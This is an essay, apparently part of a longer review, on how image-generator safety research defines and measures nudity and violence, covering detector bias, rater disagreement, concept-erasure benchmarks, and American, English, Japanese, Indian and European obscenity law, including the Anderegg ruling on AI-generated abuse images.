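The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) reported a similar bias in photographs of everyday situations. Two journalists ran hundreds of pictures of men and women through companies' image-analysis tools, which score how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is. The pictures showed people in underwear, exercising or having medical tests with partial nudity. The tools rated women as racier than men in comparable pictures, especially those showing nipples, pregnant bellies or exercise. Social media companies may use such scores to limit how many people see a picture, so a biased score can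 hurt a business run by women even if nobody deletes its posts. The companies may have changed their tools since 2023.

This bias also affects later research on generated pictures. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) uses a detector to compare how often an image generator sexualises men and women, but acknowledges that detectors tend to flag women more. If a detector flags more of the women, the generator may have shown them in fewer clothes, or the detector may be applying a stricter rule to them.

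One way to separate these explanations is to measure bare skin directly. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses a program that divides each person in a picture into regions, then calculates

$$\text{skin exposure} = \frac{A_{\text{body}}}{A_{\text{body}} + A_{\text{face}} + A_{\text{clothes}} + A_{\text{hair}}}$$

where each $A$ is an area in pixels and $A_{\text{body}}$ covers bare skin other than the face. If a person takes up 10,000 pixels, of which 4,000 are bare skin below the face, the score is 0.4 for a man or a woman. Researchers could then compare a detector's scores for men and women who show the same amount of skin.

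Even this comparison would not show which rule is right. A shirtless man and a shirtless woman may show the same amount of skin, but many people would call only the woman nude. The four-part NudeNet list follows that convention by including female but not male breasts, while the six-part list includes both. Choosing either list means taking a position on a social question, although researchers usually present the choice as a technical setting.

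### How much people disagree

A detector could at least copy human judgement if people mostly agreed. To measure this agreement, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 people and divided them into 30 groups by gender, age and ethnicity, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. The participants rated how harmful the pictures were on a five-point scale. People from at least 20 of the groups rated each picture, and the resulting dataset, DIVE, contains almost 32,000 usable responses.

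The raters' agreement score was 0.24. Scores of this kind typically compare the disagreement that researchers observe, $D_o$, with the disagreement they would expect if people answered at random, $D_e$:

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.24, people disagreed about three quarters as much as they would have by chance, though the score is low partly because the researchers had chosen difficult pictures.

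Ratings differed measurably by gender and ethnicity. A randomly picked woman's rating was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. A Black rater's score was higher than a White rater's with a probability of 0.57. The largest difference between age groups was statistically significant but far too small to matter, with a probability of only 0.503. These effects are modest, so most of the disagreement must come from differences between individuals within each group.

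Small average differences can change the decision about a particular picture. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for pictures that one group would probably call unsafe and everyone else would probably call safe. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 pictures that men would have called safe. South Asian raters flagged several sexually explicit and violent pictures that others did not. The gaps were largest for bias and stereotypes, where South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 pictures that the rest would have called safe.

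*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) likewise found that women were more sensitive to harm and that a diverse group of raters noticed social biases in pictures that experts considered safe. Neither result is much evidence about differences between countries or religions, because ethnicity is only a rough indicator of culture.

Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. When Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful other people would find a picture, the scores rose and the groups moved closer together. The probability for women and men fell from 0.55 to 0.52, and for Black and White raters from 0.57 to 0.53. The detector a company gets will therefore depend on whether it asks raters what offends them or what would offend the public.

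A vision-language judge might be able to represent several viewpoints instead of averaging them. Rastogi and colleagues tried this by prompting a small version of Google's Gemma to answer as a member of a particular group. Its rank correlation with that group's ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.23 means the model and a human rater would put two pictures in the same order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Adding examples of human ratings made little difference. Larger and newer models may well do better, but a developer would still have to choose which group's view to apply.

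### In defence of a crude standard

Defenders of detectors can reply that a crude but known rule is better than none. Anyone with the same pictures can check a claim that NudeNet found no exposed genitals at a threshold of 0.6, whereas checking a promise that a model produces nothing "inappropriate" requires first settling what the word means. A list of body parts also makes some mistakes easy to spot. Because *ScaleErasure* published separate counts, readers can see that UCE's apparent success came from armpits, bellies and feet, which they could not have learned from ratings of "safe" or "unsafe" alone.

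A crude standard can also be good enough to detect large changes. NudeNet and LlavaGuard gave different measurements of how much nudity FLUX.1 produced, but both measured a reduction with TEA on all three sets of prompts.

Researchers don't currently share one standard, since they use different versions, lists and thresholds under the same name. They could largely fix this by publishing the score for every body part in every picture, so that others can apply their own rules. It is harder to stop developers from lowering the detector's count without improving the model. SalUn's edit, for example, sometimes made the model draw plain walls. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* therefore recommends reading detector results together with those of a vision-language judge, which can also check whether the picture still shows the scene described in the prompt.

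Using a detector in place of a definition is much harder to defend when the detector decides what people may publish. A few false alarms in a benchmark make a method look slightly worse, but on a social network they can make an artist lose their audience, and they may affect women more often. Publishing the rule lets people object to it but doesn't make it fair.

### What more labels can settle

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, poor picture quality or having too few raters, and collecting more labels can reduce it. Suppose 60% of the public would call a picture pornographic. A random panel of five people would reach the opposite verdict about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of 101. More labels can establish what most people think, and developers can use them to train a more accurate detector.

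Collecting more labels cannot settle whether a 60% majority should decide for the other 40%, or who belongs on the panel of raters. Suppose that 65% of one group and 40% of another consider a picture pornographic. If the first group makes up 80% of the panel, 60% of the raters will call the picture pornographic. If it makes up 20%, only 45% will. Thousands of extra labels would make both figures more precise, but the 15-point gap between them would remain.

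Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report both kinds of disagreement in *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models*, an earlier version of the 13-method benchmark. Some pictures were hard to label because Stable Diffusion had drawn them badly, and a better generator would help with those. Others remained ambiguous, although the team tried to define each category, because people differ in how open they are about sexual content.

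The choice of threshold involves values too, even with a perfect score. Let $p$ be the probability that a picture is nude, $c_{\text{miss}}$ the harm from showing a nude by mistake, and $c_{\text{false}}$ the harm from blocking a harmless picture. Blocking does less expected harm than showing when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

*GEM* (2026), another erasure paper, counts nudity in its results at a threshold of 0.6, following earlier work, but covers body parts in its own illustrations at 0.2 to avoid distressing readers. If NudeNet's scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.2 would suit someone who thinks showing a nude is four times as bad as blocking a harmless picture, and 0.6 would suit someone who thinks blocking the harmless picture is one and a half times as bad as showing the nude. More labels could make the probabilities more accurate,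 but people would still have to decide how much weight to give each mistake.

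## Whether obscenity law can supply the line

British and American courts have argued for more than 150 years about which sexual pictures a government may ban. A developer who would rather not choose a rule could borrow theirs, but the American one would be hard for an image detector to apply, even though it has only three parts. Jurors apply it to a magazine or a film after hearing evidence about the work. A detector receives only the picture, and most of what jurors have to decide depends on information outside it.

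### From Hicklin to Pope

In *R v Hicklin* (1868), Lord Chief Justice Cockburn defined obscene material by its tendency "to deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences". The case concerned Henry Scott, who sold an anti-Catholic pamphlet about the questions priests put to women in confession. The court let the authorities destroy his stock even though he wanted to attack the Catholic Church, not to arouse readers.

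Under this test, a court could condemn a book for the possible effect of one passage on the most impressionable reader. Some American courts used it until the Supreme Court rejected it in *Roth v. United States* (1957). Jurors now had to decide whether the average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that the dominant theme of the whole work appealed to "prurient interest", roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. The Court also held that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity.

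A filter on a public image generator can unintentionally recreate much of the *Hicklin* test. The detector classifies each picture apart from the work it belongs to, and a company that sets a single threshold for all its users will probably set it for the youngest.

After *Roth*, the justices still disagreed about how to define obscenity. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager who had shown the French film *Les Amants*. Ohio objected almost entirely to one love scene near the end. Six of the nine justices voted to reverse the conviction, but no opinion had the support of more than two. Justice Potter Stewart thought that the Constitution allowed governments to punish only "hard-core pornography". He doubted that he could ever define it, but wrote, "I know it when I see it", and said that this film was not it. Chief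 Justice Earl Warren, who dissented, asked who could define hard-core pornography any more clearly than obscenity.

For several years the Court had no agreed test. From 1967 it reversed a conviction whenever at least five justices, each using their own standard, thought the First Amendment protected the material. It decided 31 cases this way.

The present test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). Marvin Miller had posted brochures for illustrated sex books to people who had not asked for them, and a restaurant manager in Newport Beach opened one envelope with his mother. Five judges agreed that a work is obscene only if it meets all of these conditions:

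- An average person who applies the community's current standards would think that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest.
- The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
- The work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Court gave examples of conduct that a state could list: real or simulated sexual acts, masturbation, excretion and "lewd exhibition of the genitals". Violence without sex falls outside the test. A year later, in *Jenkins v. Georgia*, the Court overturned a conviction for showing the Hollywood film *Carnal Knowledge* and said that nudity alone does not make a work obscene.

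*Miller* left open whose opinion of a work's value should count. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), which began when detectives in Rockford, Illinois, bought magazines from two bookshop attendants. The trial judges had told jurors to assess the magazines, including their value, as ordinary adults in Illinois would. The majority held that this standard was wrong for value, which does not depend on local approval. It said jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, and that a reasonable person could do so even if most people would not. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted this as the best reading of *Miller* but thought nobody could assess artistic value objectively, since accomplished people had found "art in the replication of a soup can".

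### Miller as a labelling rule

To train a detector on this test, a developer would have to turn it into a rule that gives every picture a 1 (obscene) or a 0 (not obscene). Let $W$ be the whole work and $k$ the community whose jurors decide. Then

$$\text{obscene}(W, k) = P_k(W) \times O_k(W) \times \big(1 - V(W)\big)$$

$P_k$ is 1 if the average adult in community $k$ would find that the work appeals to prurient interest. $O_k$ is 1 if the work shows sexual conduct listed in state law, in a way that community $k$ finds patently offensive. $V$ is 1 if a reasonable person would find serious value in the work. $V$ has no subscript $k$ because, under *Pope*, value is not supposed to vary by community.

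Jurors in two hypothetical towns look at the same oil painting of two adults having sex, with their genitals in full view. The sexual conduct covered by the state's obscenity law includes intercourse.

| | Town A | Town B | What a labeller needs besides the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prurient interest, $P_k$ | 1 | 0 | The town's current standards and the rest of the work |
| Patently offensive sexual conduct, $O_k$ | 1 | 0 | The town's standards and the text of state law |
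| Result if the work has no serious value ($V = 0$) | 1 | 0 | Knowledge of art, politics or science, and of the rest of the work |
| Result if it has serious value ($V = 1$) | 0 | 0 | The same |

If the painting has no serious value, it is obscene in Town A and lawful in Town B. But a detector is a function of the pixels, so it must return the same answer for the same file in both towns. That answer will be wrong in one of them, however much data the detector is trained on.

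A hosted service could also give the detector the user's location, but it would then need to know the standards of every community. Asking people in each town would provide some of this information. A majority vote of their answers is a reasonable stand-in for the average person's view of prurience, but it is the wrong way to decide whether a work has serious value. If 30% of raters found serious value in the painting and could explain why, a jury following *Pope* might well agree.

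The location would also be hard to interpret because federal appeals courts have disagreed about which community's standards apply to material distributed online. The Ninth Circuit required a national standard in *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), but the Eleventh Circuit kept the local standard in *United States v. Little* (2010).

The words "taken as a whole" cause a separate problem, because a generated picture may be the entire work or one panel of an unfinished 200-page graphic novel. A detector that checked *Les Amants* frame by frame would have flagged the love scene, the one part Ohio objected to. The judges who cleared the film considered that scene as a small part of a story about a failed marriage. But context does not always protect a work. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier remark that a quotation from Voltaire at the front of an obscene book does not protect it.

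Serious value is even harder to determine from the pixels. In Scalia's soup can example, a painting of a can and the manufacturer's own picture of it may look almost identical, but museums hang only the painting. If a model imitated the explicit painting for a user who merely wanted pornography, a jury might find less value in the copy than in the original, a difference that a detector would have to find in two nearly identical files.

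A developer could still use the list of sexual conduct. A model can learn to recognise intercourse or masturbation fairly well, and a picture that shows nothing on a state's list is not obscene in that state. Applying the list would clear most of the breastfeeding photographs, medical illustrations and beach pictures that cause trouble for nudity detectors. "Lewd exhibition of the genitals" is harder to detect, because somebody has to decide what makes an exhibition lewd.

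Most developers would probably find *Miller* far too permissive as a product rule, because a model that blocked only images that are obscene under the test would still produce a great deal of ordinary pornography.

### What other countries' laws would allow

A model available worldwide also reaches people in countries with different obscenity tests. The table gives rough predictions for three kinds of picture, assuming that the pictures show only imaginary adults and that the service distributes them to adults.

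| Law | Nude portrait | The explicit painting | Ordinary pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, *Miller* | Yes | Yes if it has serious value, otherwise depends on the place | Depends on the place |
| England, Obscene Publications Act 1959 | Yes | Yes | Mostly yes |
| Japan, Article 175 | Yes if the genitals are hidden, otherwise uncertain | Risky without blurring | Only with the genitals blurred |
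| India, *Aveek Sarkar* | Yes, unless it is meant to arouse | Uncertain | No |
| European Court of Human Rights, *Handyside* | Largely up to each country | Largely up to each country | Largely up to each country |

England still uses the words "deprave and corrupt", but since the 1959 Act jurors have considered an article as a whole and its effect on the people likely to see it, rather than on anyone who might come across it. Publishers can also argue that a work serves the public good, for example by contributing to art or science. Since 2019, prosecutors' guidance has advised against charges over pictures of lawful, consensual acts between adults if nobody suffers serious harm and the likely audience is adult. An image generator for adults could therefore produce most ordinary pornography, while the same pictures in a homework app for children could be criminal. The developer would need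 to know the audience before choosing what to erase.

Japan comes closest to a rule that a detector could apply. Article 175 of its Penal Code bans the distribution and public display of obscene material without defining it. In 1957 Japan's Supreme Court described such material as exciting sexual desire, offending an ordinary person's sense of sexual shame and violating proper ideas of sexual morality. In practice, publishers hide genitals behind a blur or mosaic. A program could do the same to every picture, but it would sometimes be stricter than the courts. In 2008 the Supreme Court allowed a book of photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe in which some genitals were visible, partly because of its artistic value. Courts also acquitted the artist Megumi Igarashi over decorated plaster casts of her vulva, but they fined her for distributing the data from a 3D scan of it, and the Supreme Court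 upheld the fine in 2020. Police have already applied Article 175 to AI-generated images, arresting four people in April 2025 on suspicion of selling AI-generated posters of naked women.

India's Supreme Court used *Hicklin* for decades and abandoned it in *Aveek Sarkar v. State of West Bengal* (2014). A newspaper and a sports magazine had reprinted a photograph of the tennis player Boris Becker and his fiancée, Barbara Feltus, both naked, with his arm across her breasts. The judges applied contemporary community standards and held that a picture of a naked woman is not obscene unless it tends to arouse sexual desire. They also considered the accompanying article, in which the couple spoke out against racism. An image generator could reproduce the pose, but it would not normally have any information about the article the picture was for. An image made to arouse would still fail the court's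 test, so the ruling does not legalise pornography.

Courts in different countries have disagreed about whether the same book is obscene. Japan's Supreme Court found a translation of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* obscene in 1957, an English jury acquitted the novel's publisher in 1960, and India's Supreme Court found the novel obscene in 1964.

The European Court of Human Rights has declined to impose a common standard. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), it upheld the English conviction of Richard Handyside, who had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a section on sex. The book circulated freely in most other member countries, and the judges said that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But they found no uniform European conception of morals and gave national authorities some room to judge for themselves. In *Müller v. Switzerland*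 (1988), the court let the Swiss canton of Fribourg fine an artist for exhibiting sexually explicit paintings. Much as in the example of the two towns, he had shown similar work elsewhere without prosecution.

### Obscene pictures at home and the Anderegg case

Even if every court agreed that a picture was obscene, a person might still have the right to keep it. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, and the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction for possessing them. The Court said the state "has no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house", what he may read or watch. The right is narrow, because later rulings let the government punish people who sell obscene material, and people who import it or carry it across state lines even for their own use. English law is stricter and has made it a crime since 2008 to possess some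 "extreme" pornographic images.

A case involving Stable Diffusion has tested *Stanley*. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, ran the model on his laptop, made obscene pictures of children and sent some to a minor. As Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* notes, prosecutors did not allege that any picture showed a real child, unlike in most federal cases over AI-generated abuse images at the time. When police arrested him in 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM", but the courts have drawn a distinction that her statement omits.

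On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the trial judge's dismissal of the possession charge in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government argued that the case involved interstate commerce because Anderegg had downloaded the software and his computer had crossed state lines. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. They also rejected the argument that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults, since the 1969 ruling depended on where the films were, not on what they showed.

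The government then had to explain why the court should treat generated pictures like photographs of real abuse, which people have no right to keep even at home. It argued that offenders use such images to groom children, that the images make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real ones, and that investigators can no longer tell the two apart. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which protected computer-generated sexual images of imaginary minors if they were not obscene. The Seventh Circuit expressed misgivings about applying such an old ruling to modern image generators, but said only the Supreme Court could change it.

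The decision covers only the possession charge. Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing obscene images and of transferring obscene material to a minor. The government normally had until 23 November to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, and news outlets do not seem to have reported a request by early December.

Two of the three judges separately asked the Supreme Court for more guidance. They suggested that generated images might affect demand for real ones in a way nobody considered in 2002, because developers have trained models on datasets that contained photographs of abuse. PACT (2026), a child-protection group, likewise objects that such images draw on existing material, and wants the Court to revisit its "dial-up-era jurisprudence". Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also calls for clarification in *Modifying an Obscenity Law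 Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* (2026).

Under *Stanley* and *Anderegg*, the legality of an image can depend on how it is made, kept and shared, which a developer cannot encode in a model's weights. The same file may be legal to keep at home but criminal to email. Because the production charge in *Anderegg* has not been dismissed, making an obscene picture at home may be a crime even where keeping it is not. The right to keep obscene material does not include a right to be supplied with it, so a company that hosts a model and sends an obscene picture to a customer could be distributing it. This does not apply to someone who runs an open model on a laptop, because no one is sending them the picture.

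### Age checks and a proposed national definition

What counts as obscene under American law also depends on the viewer's age. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes commercial websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Texas defines this material with a version of *Miller* adjusted for minors, so a work is exempt only if it has serious value for them. The majority reasoned that states may keep children away from material that is obscene for them, and that age checks burden adults only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the Court should have applied stricter scrutiny because adults have a right to see much of the material.

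*Paxton* supports a service that shows different pictures to adults and children, but it is little help to a developer who edits the weights. The one-third rule is also awkward to apply to image generators, because most of what a generator can produce does not exist until a user asks for it, whereas an ordinary pornographic site has a countable stock of pictures.

Senator Mike Lee of Utah wants to replace local standards with a single definition. In *Lee Bill Establishes Obscenity Definition Across States* (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, 2025), he blames "hazy and unenforceable legal definitions" for the spread of extreme pornography to children. When he introduced an earlier version of the bill, his office made a similar complaint about *Miller* and the internet in *Sen. Lee Introduces the Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2022).

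The current text, the U.S. Congress' *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2025), keeps prurient interest and serious value but omits community standards and patent offensiveness. In their place, it requires that the work show sexual acts, sexual contact or a lewd display of genitals, and that it do so with an "objective intent to arouse, titillate, or gratify" somebody's sexual desires. As a labelling rule, it would be

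$$\text{obscene}(W) = P(W) \times I(W) \times \big(1 - V(W)\big)$$

where $I$ is 1 if the work shows the listed conduct with the required intent. The community $k$ has disappeared, so Town A and Town B would have to give the painting the same label. This is exactly what a developer with one model for the whole country would want.

However, the bill replaces one hidden fact with another, the intent behind the picture. A photographer's intent may be clear from how they sell a picture, but a generated picture involves a user who wrote the prompt, a company that trained the model, and perhaps a second user who posted the result elsewhere. The bill does not specify whose intent counts. It also no longer specifies whose reaction determines $P$, whether a work appeals to prurient interest.

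Removing patent offensiveness would widen the ban considerably. Most commercial pornography aims to arouse, so its makers would have to defend it mainly by showing that it has serious value or by denying that its appeal is prurient. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that the bill worried free-speech advocates and could lead to a national ban on pornography. The bill would also remove a requirement in existing communications law that the sender of obscene material intend to abuse, threaten or harass someone. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, highlights this change on its page *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act of 2025* (2025).

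Under *Miller*, patent offensiveness is part of the constitutional minimum, so Congress cannot remove it by ordinary statute. If the bill passed, courts would have to read that condition back into the new definition, strike the definition down or change their own test. They may never face that choice, because the bill may not pass. LegiList's bill-tracking page, *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2025), listed no action as of June 2026 beyond the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day Lee introduced it.

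### Whether juries' flexibility can help a developer

Many judges have defended the vagueness of obscenity law as useful. In 1913 Learned Hand, a federal judge in New York, suggested that "obscene" should mark "the present critical point in the compromise between candor and shame". He did not mind that its meaning would change, because such a word need not preserve the morals of one period. A list of forbidden pictures from 1913 would look absurd today, whereas a jury applies current standards.

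Warren added that courts manage well enough with "negligence", which also lacks a precise definition, but he admitted that obscenity is harder because it involves free expression. The *Miller* majority likewise accepted that juries would sometimes reach different verdicts on the same material, as they do with other crimes. The majority considered it neither realistic nor sound to make Maine or Mississippi tolerate what people accept in Las Vegas.

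William Brennan, who wrote the Court's opinion in *Roth*, had abandoned this defence by 1973, having concluded that no formula could separate obscenity from protected expression clearly enough to warn people what was illegal. Earlier, in *Jacobellis*, he had made an argument that applies even better to image generators. He wrote that if one community condemns a film, exhibitors elsewhere will hesitate to show it, because few people will risk prison to test whether their own community is more tolerant.

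Suppose that a jury in any one place has a 5% chance of finding a picture obscene. If a publisher sells it in 50 places and the verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one conviction is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

Real verdicts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a cautious publisher would still follow the strictest places. The U.S. Supreme Court answered in *Miller* that a single national standard would also suppress material, because it would forbid some works in places where people accept them. Both arguments are sound, and a developer who publishes one set of weights faces both problems. Following the strictest community would deny everybody else lawful pictures, while following an average would give some communities pictures that their juries would condemn.

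The defence of vagueness also relies on safeguards that a model lacks. Jurors consider a particular work after publication, and both sides can present evidence about its purpose and value. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and American juries must be unanimous to convict in serious criminal cases. If 90% of the public would call a picture obscene, twelve randomly chosen jurors would all call it obscene on their first vote only about 28% of the time ($0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$). Discussion would often change the result, but the system leans towards acquittal. A detector trained on majority labels, by contrast, might block a picture that only 51% of raters objected to.

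If a jury convicts, an appeals court can look at the work for itself, as the Supreme Court did with *Carnal Knowledge*, and another jury can take a different view ten years later. An edited model has no equivalent process, and the copies people have already downloaded will still reflect the developer's decision after public attitudes have changed.

A hosted service can preserve more of what makes juries tolerable, because it can hear complaints and revise its rules. This process is much quicker and cruder than a trial, and the company rules on complaints against itself. But its rules can change with circumstances, so the argument for flexible standards supports filtering much better than it supports erasure or removing training images.

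A developer who publishes open weights could still borrow *Miller*'s list of sexual conduct and try to suppress only pictures that plainly show it. This would spare nude portraits and pictures of breastfeeding, and others could check whether the suppression worked. It would also suppress the explicit painting in both towns, even if a reasonable person would find serious value in it. The developer might have good reasons to accept that loss, but could not claim that obscenity law required it.

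## Violence as a separate case

The *Miller* test covers only sexual conduct, so a developer who wants to erase violence can't borrow a definition from American obscenity law. Violence is also harder to specify than nudity, which a rule can at least define by listing body parts. Violence is something one person does to another, and a still picture shows only a moment of it. A fist against a jaw could come from a boxing match, a film set or an assault, and a surgeon and a torturer may both hold a blade to somebody's skin. The picture may not show the consent and purpose that distinguish these cases. Most people would also call a picture of a man kneeling in front of a soldier's rifle violent, even though it shows no injury.

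The word "violence" also covers a wide range of severity. Almost everyone would accept a model that refuses to draw realistic torture, but far fewer would accept one that can't draw a boxer.

### How researchers label violence

The I2P prompts come from Lexica, a searchable collection of generated pictures and their prompts. For the violence category, *Safe Latent Diffusion* used the search phrases "violence", "violence acts", "suffering" and "humiliation". For each phrase, the researchers collected the prompts behind up to 250 of the closest-matching pictures. A prompt for a portrait of a grieving widow could end up under violence because she is suffering. A separate "shocking" category used "shocking", "bodily fluids", "obscene gestures" and "profane subjects that may shock or disgust". This category overlaps with violence, since a bloody wound could belong to either, but it also covers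 nonviolent content such as a raised middle finger.

Chen and colleagues found so many inconsistencies in I2P's categories that they relabelled the pictures. Their labellers saw violence in 10% and horror in 21% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the full set of prompts.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* scored violent pictures mainly with Q16, a classifier that does not detect violence specifically. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced Q16 to help people document datasets. It is named after a question in a standard documentation form about whether a dataset contains anything that might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety. Its developers trained it on 2,941 photographs that 2,716 people had rated from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy). They used pictures with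 an average rating below 2.5 as bad examples and those above 3.5 as good ones.

Q16 uses CLIP to turn a picture $x$ into a vector $v(x)$. Training produces two more vectors, one for each kind of example, and the classifier flags the picture if

$$\cos(v(x), z_{\text{bad}}) > \cos(v(x), z_{\text{good}})$$

The classifier labeled 96% of test pictures correctly, but the test left out the 1,267 photographs (43% of the collection) with middling ratings, which are presumably the ones people would disagree about.

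When Schramowski and colleagues ran a stricter version of the classifier on ImageNet, it flagged 40,501 of about 1.3 million pictures. The most common categories were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but it also flagged hundreds of pictures of ticks and spiders. The researchers warned that the classifier may mostly reflect the morals of the people who rated the photographs, and advised against deleting pictures based on its output alone. A classifier trained on moral disapproval could easily flag a picture of an unused guillotine but miss the blood in a picture of a rescue.

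Moon and colleagues let a language model define violence for their benchmark. It listed 16 attributes of "violent" content, including "conflict", "fight", "injury", "war", "torture" and "murder". No person had to decide whether "conflict" is violent. The language model then wrote prompts that combined up to three of the attributes. One describes civilians fleeing a bombed city, which could illustrate a news story, and another describes a stranger's hand around a woman's neck. A vision-language model judged the results by comparing each picture with three that the unedited model had made from the same prompt. The team checked this judge on Disney characters and art styles, which have much more distinctive features than violence does.

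### Erasing violence compared with erasing nudity

Both benchmarks tested some of the same methods on nudity and violence. The table shows how much each method reduced the number of nude or violent pictures generated from ordinary prompts.

| Method | Nudity, Moon and colleagues | Violence, Moon and colleagues | Nudity, Chen and colleagues | Violence, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 56% | 47% | 67% | 88% |
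| ESD-u | 57% | 49% | 64% | 18% |
| AC | 47% | 30% | 47% | 79% |
| MACE | 23% | 46% | 65% | 57% |
| UCE | 0% | 5% | 65% | 65% |

(The figures from Chen and colleagues are for I2P prompts and for models edited against one theme at a time. Moon and colleagues erased nudity, violence and disturbing content together.)

Violence isn't consistently harder to erase than nudity. ESD-u did worse on violence in both benchmarks, but AC and Safe Latent Diffusion did worse on it in one and better in the other. Results with hostile prompts were also mixed. Five of the seven methods that Moon and colleagues tested did clearly better on nudity, while nine of the 13 that Chen and colleagues tested did better on violence.

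The scoring probably explains part of the high figures for violence. Chen and colleagues' detector checked for "violence", "fight", "corpse", "weapons" or "blood", and the text-based methods were given the same five words to erase. A method that removes guns and blood will score well on this test even if it still draws one man strangling another. The high figures may therefore mean that guns and blood are easy to remove.

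The choice of words also matters more for violence than for sexual content. Chen and colleagues used negative prompts to test whether suppressing one word also suppressed related ones. Suppressing "nudity" removed at least 60% of the unwanted pictures for each of the other three sexual words they tried. Suppressing "violence" removed 70% for "weapons" but only 39% for "blood", and suppressing "weapons" removed none for "fight". These tests used fewer than about 20 pictures per word, so the exact percentages mean little, but a larger test on I2P had a similar result. All nine text-based methods reduced violence more when they had five words to erase instead of two, while a longer list helped only five of them with nudity.

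The two versions of ESD also performed differently on nudity and violence. ESD-u was better at removing nudity, but ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers, removed 40% of violent pictures on I2P, compared with 18% for ESD-u. In the earlier version of their benchmark, Chen and colleagues suggested that ESD-u suits tangible targets and ESD-x suits "atmosphere", in which they included violence. In the later version, they described violence as typically concrete, like nudity, and only horror as abstract. Both descriptions seem partly right to me, because a violent picture can contain concrete objects such as blood as well as a general sense of menace.

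Erasing violence also tends to damage other pictures more than erasing nudity does. For 11 of Chen and colleagues' 13 methods, the model matched everyday captions less well after a violence edit than after a nudity edit. The difference was usually small, but AdvUnlearn, which removed 94% of violent pictures on I2P, dropped to a matching score of 20.6, compared with 24.1 after its nudity edit. In *GrOCE*, Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) suggest this happens because a model stores violence close to ideas such as conflict and action, so an edit can alter those too. They add that a UCE edit against "violence" may fail when somebody rephrases the prompt. Both points are plausible, but their experiments erased things like cartoon characters and art styles.

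Filtering sexual pictures out of the training data did not reduce violent output. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*'s test, violence prompts produced inappropriate pictures 43% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 44% of the time with version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. Steering at its strongest setting lowered version 1.4's rate to 14%, and false alarms by the Q16 classifier could account for much of that 14%.

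### Violent pictures in American, English and German law

The US Supreme Court has twice refused to treat violence like obscenity. *United States v. Stevens* (2010) concerned a man who sold videos of dogfights. A federal law banned the sale of pictures of illegal animal cruelty unless they had serious value, an exception modelled on *Miller*. The government argued that courts should weigh a category of speech's value against its harm to society, and the Court called this "startling and dangerous". It struck the law down eight to one, partly because the wording could cover hunting videos. Congress then passed a narrower law against obscene films of animals being crushed or tortured.

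In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had copied much of the *Miller* test and replaced sex with killing, maiming and sexual assault. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the obscenity exception covers only sexual conduct, and that children have always had violent stories, such as "Hansel and Gretel", in which the siblings bake their captor in an oven. Justice Breyer, who dissented, found it odd that a state may stop a shop from selling a 13-year-old a magazine with a picture of a naked woman, but not a game in which the player ties up, tortures and kills her.

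American law therefore gives developers almost no guidance on which violent pictures to suppress, though they are free to suppress any they like.

England bans some violent pictures if they are also pornographic. Under the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, it is a crime to possess a pornographic image that is grossly offensive or obscene and that explicitly and realistically shows certain acts. These include acts that threaten a person's life or are likely to cause serious injury to the breasts, genitals or anus, and Parliament added rape in 2015. The people in the picture must look real to a reasonable viewer, so a photorealistic generated image can qualify but a cartoon does not. A detector could learn to recognise several of these acts, but it would also have to judge whether the picture was made mainly for sexual arousal.

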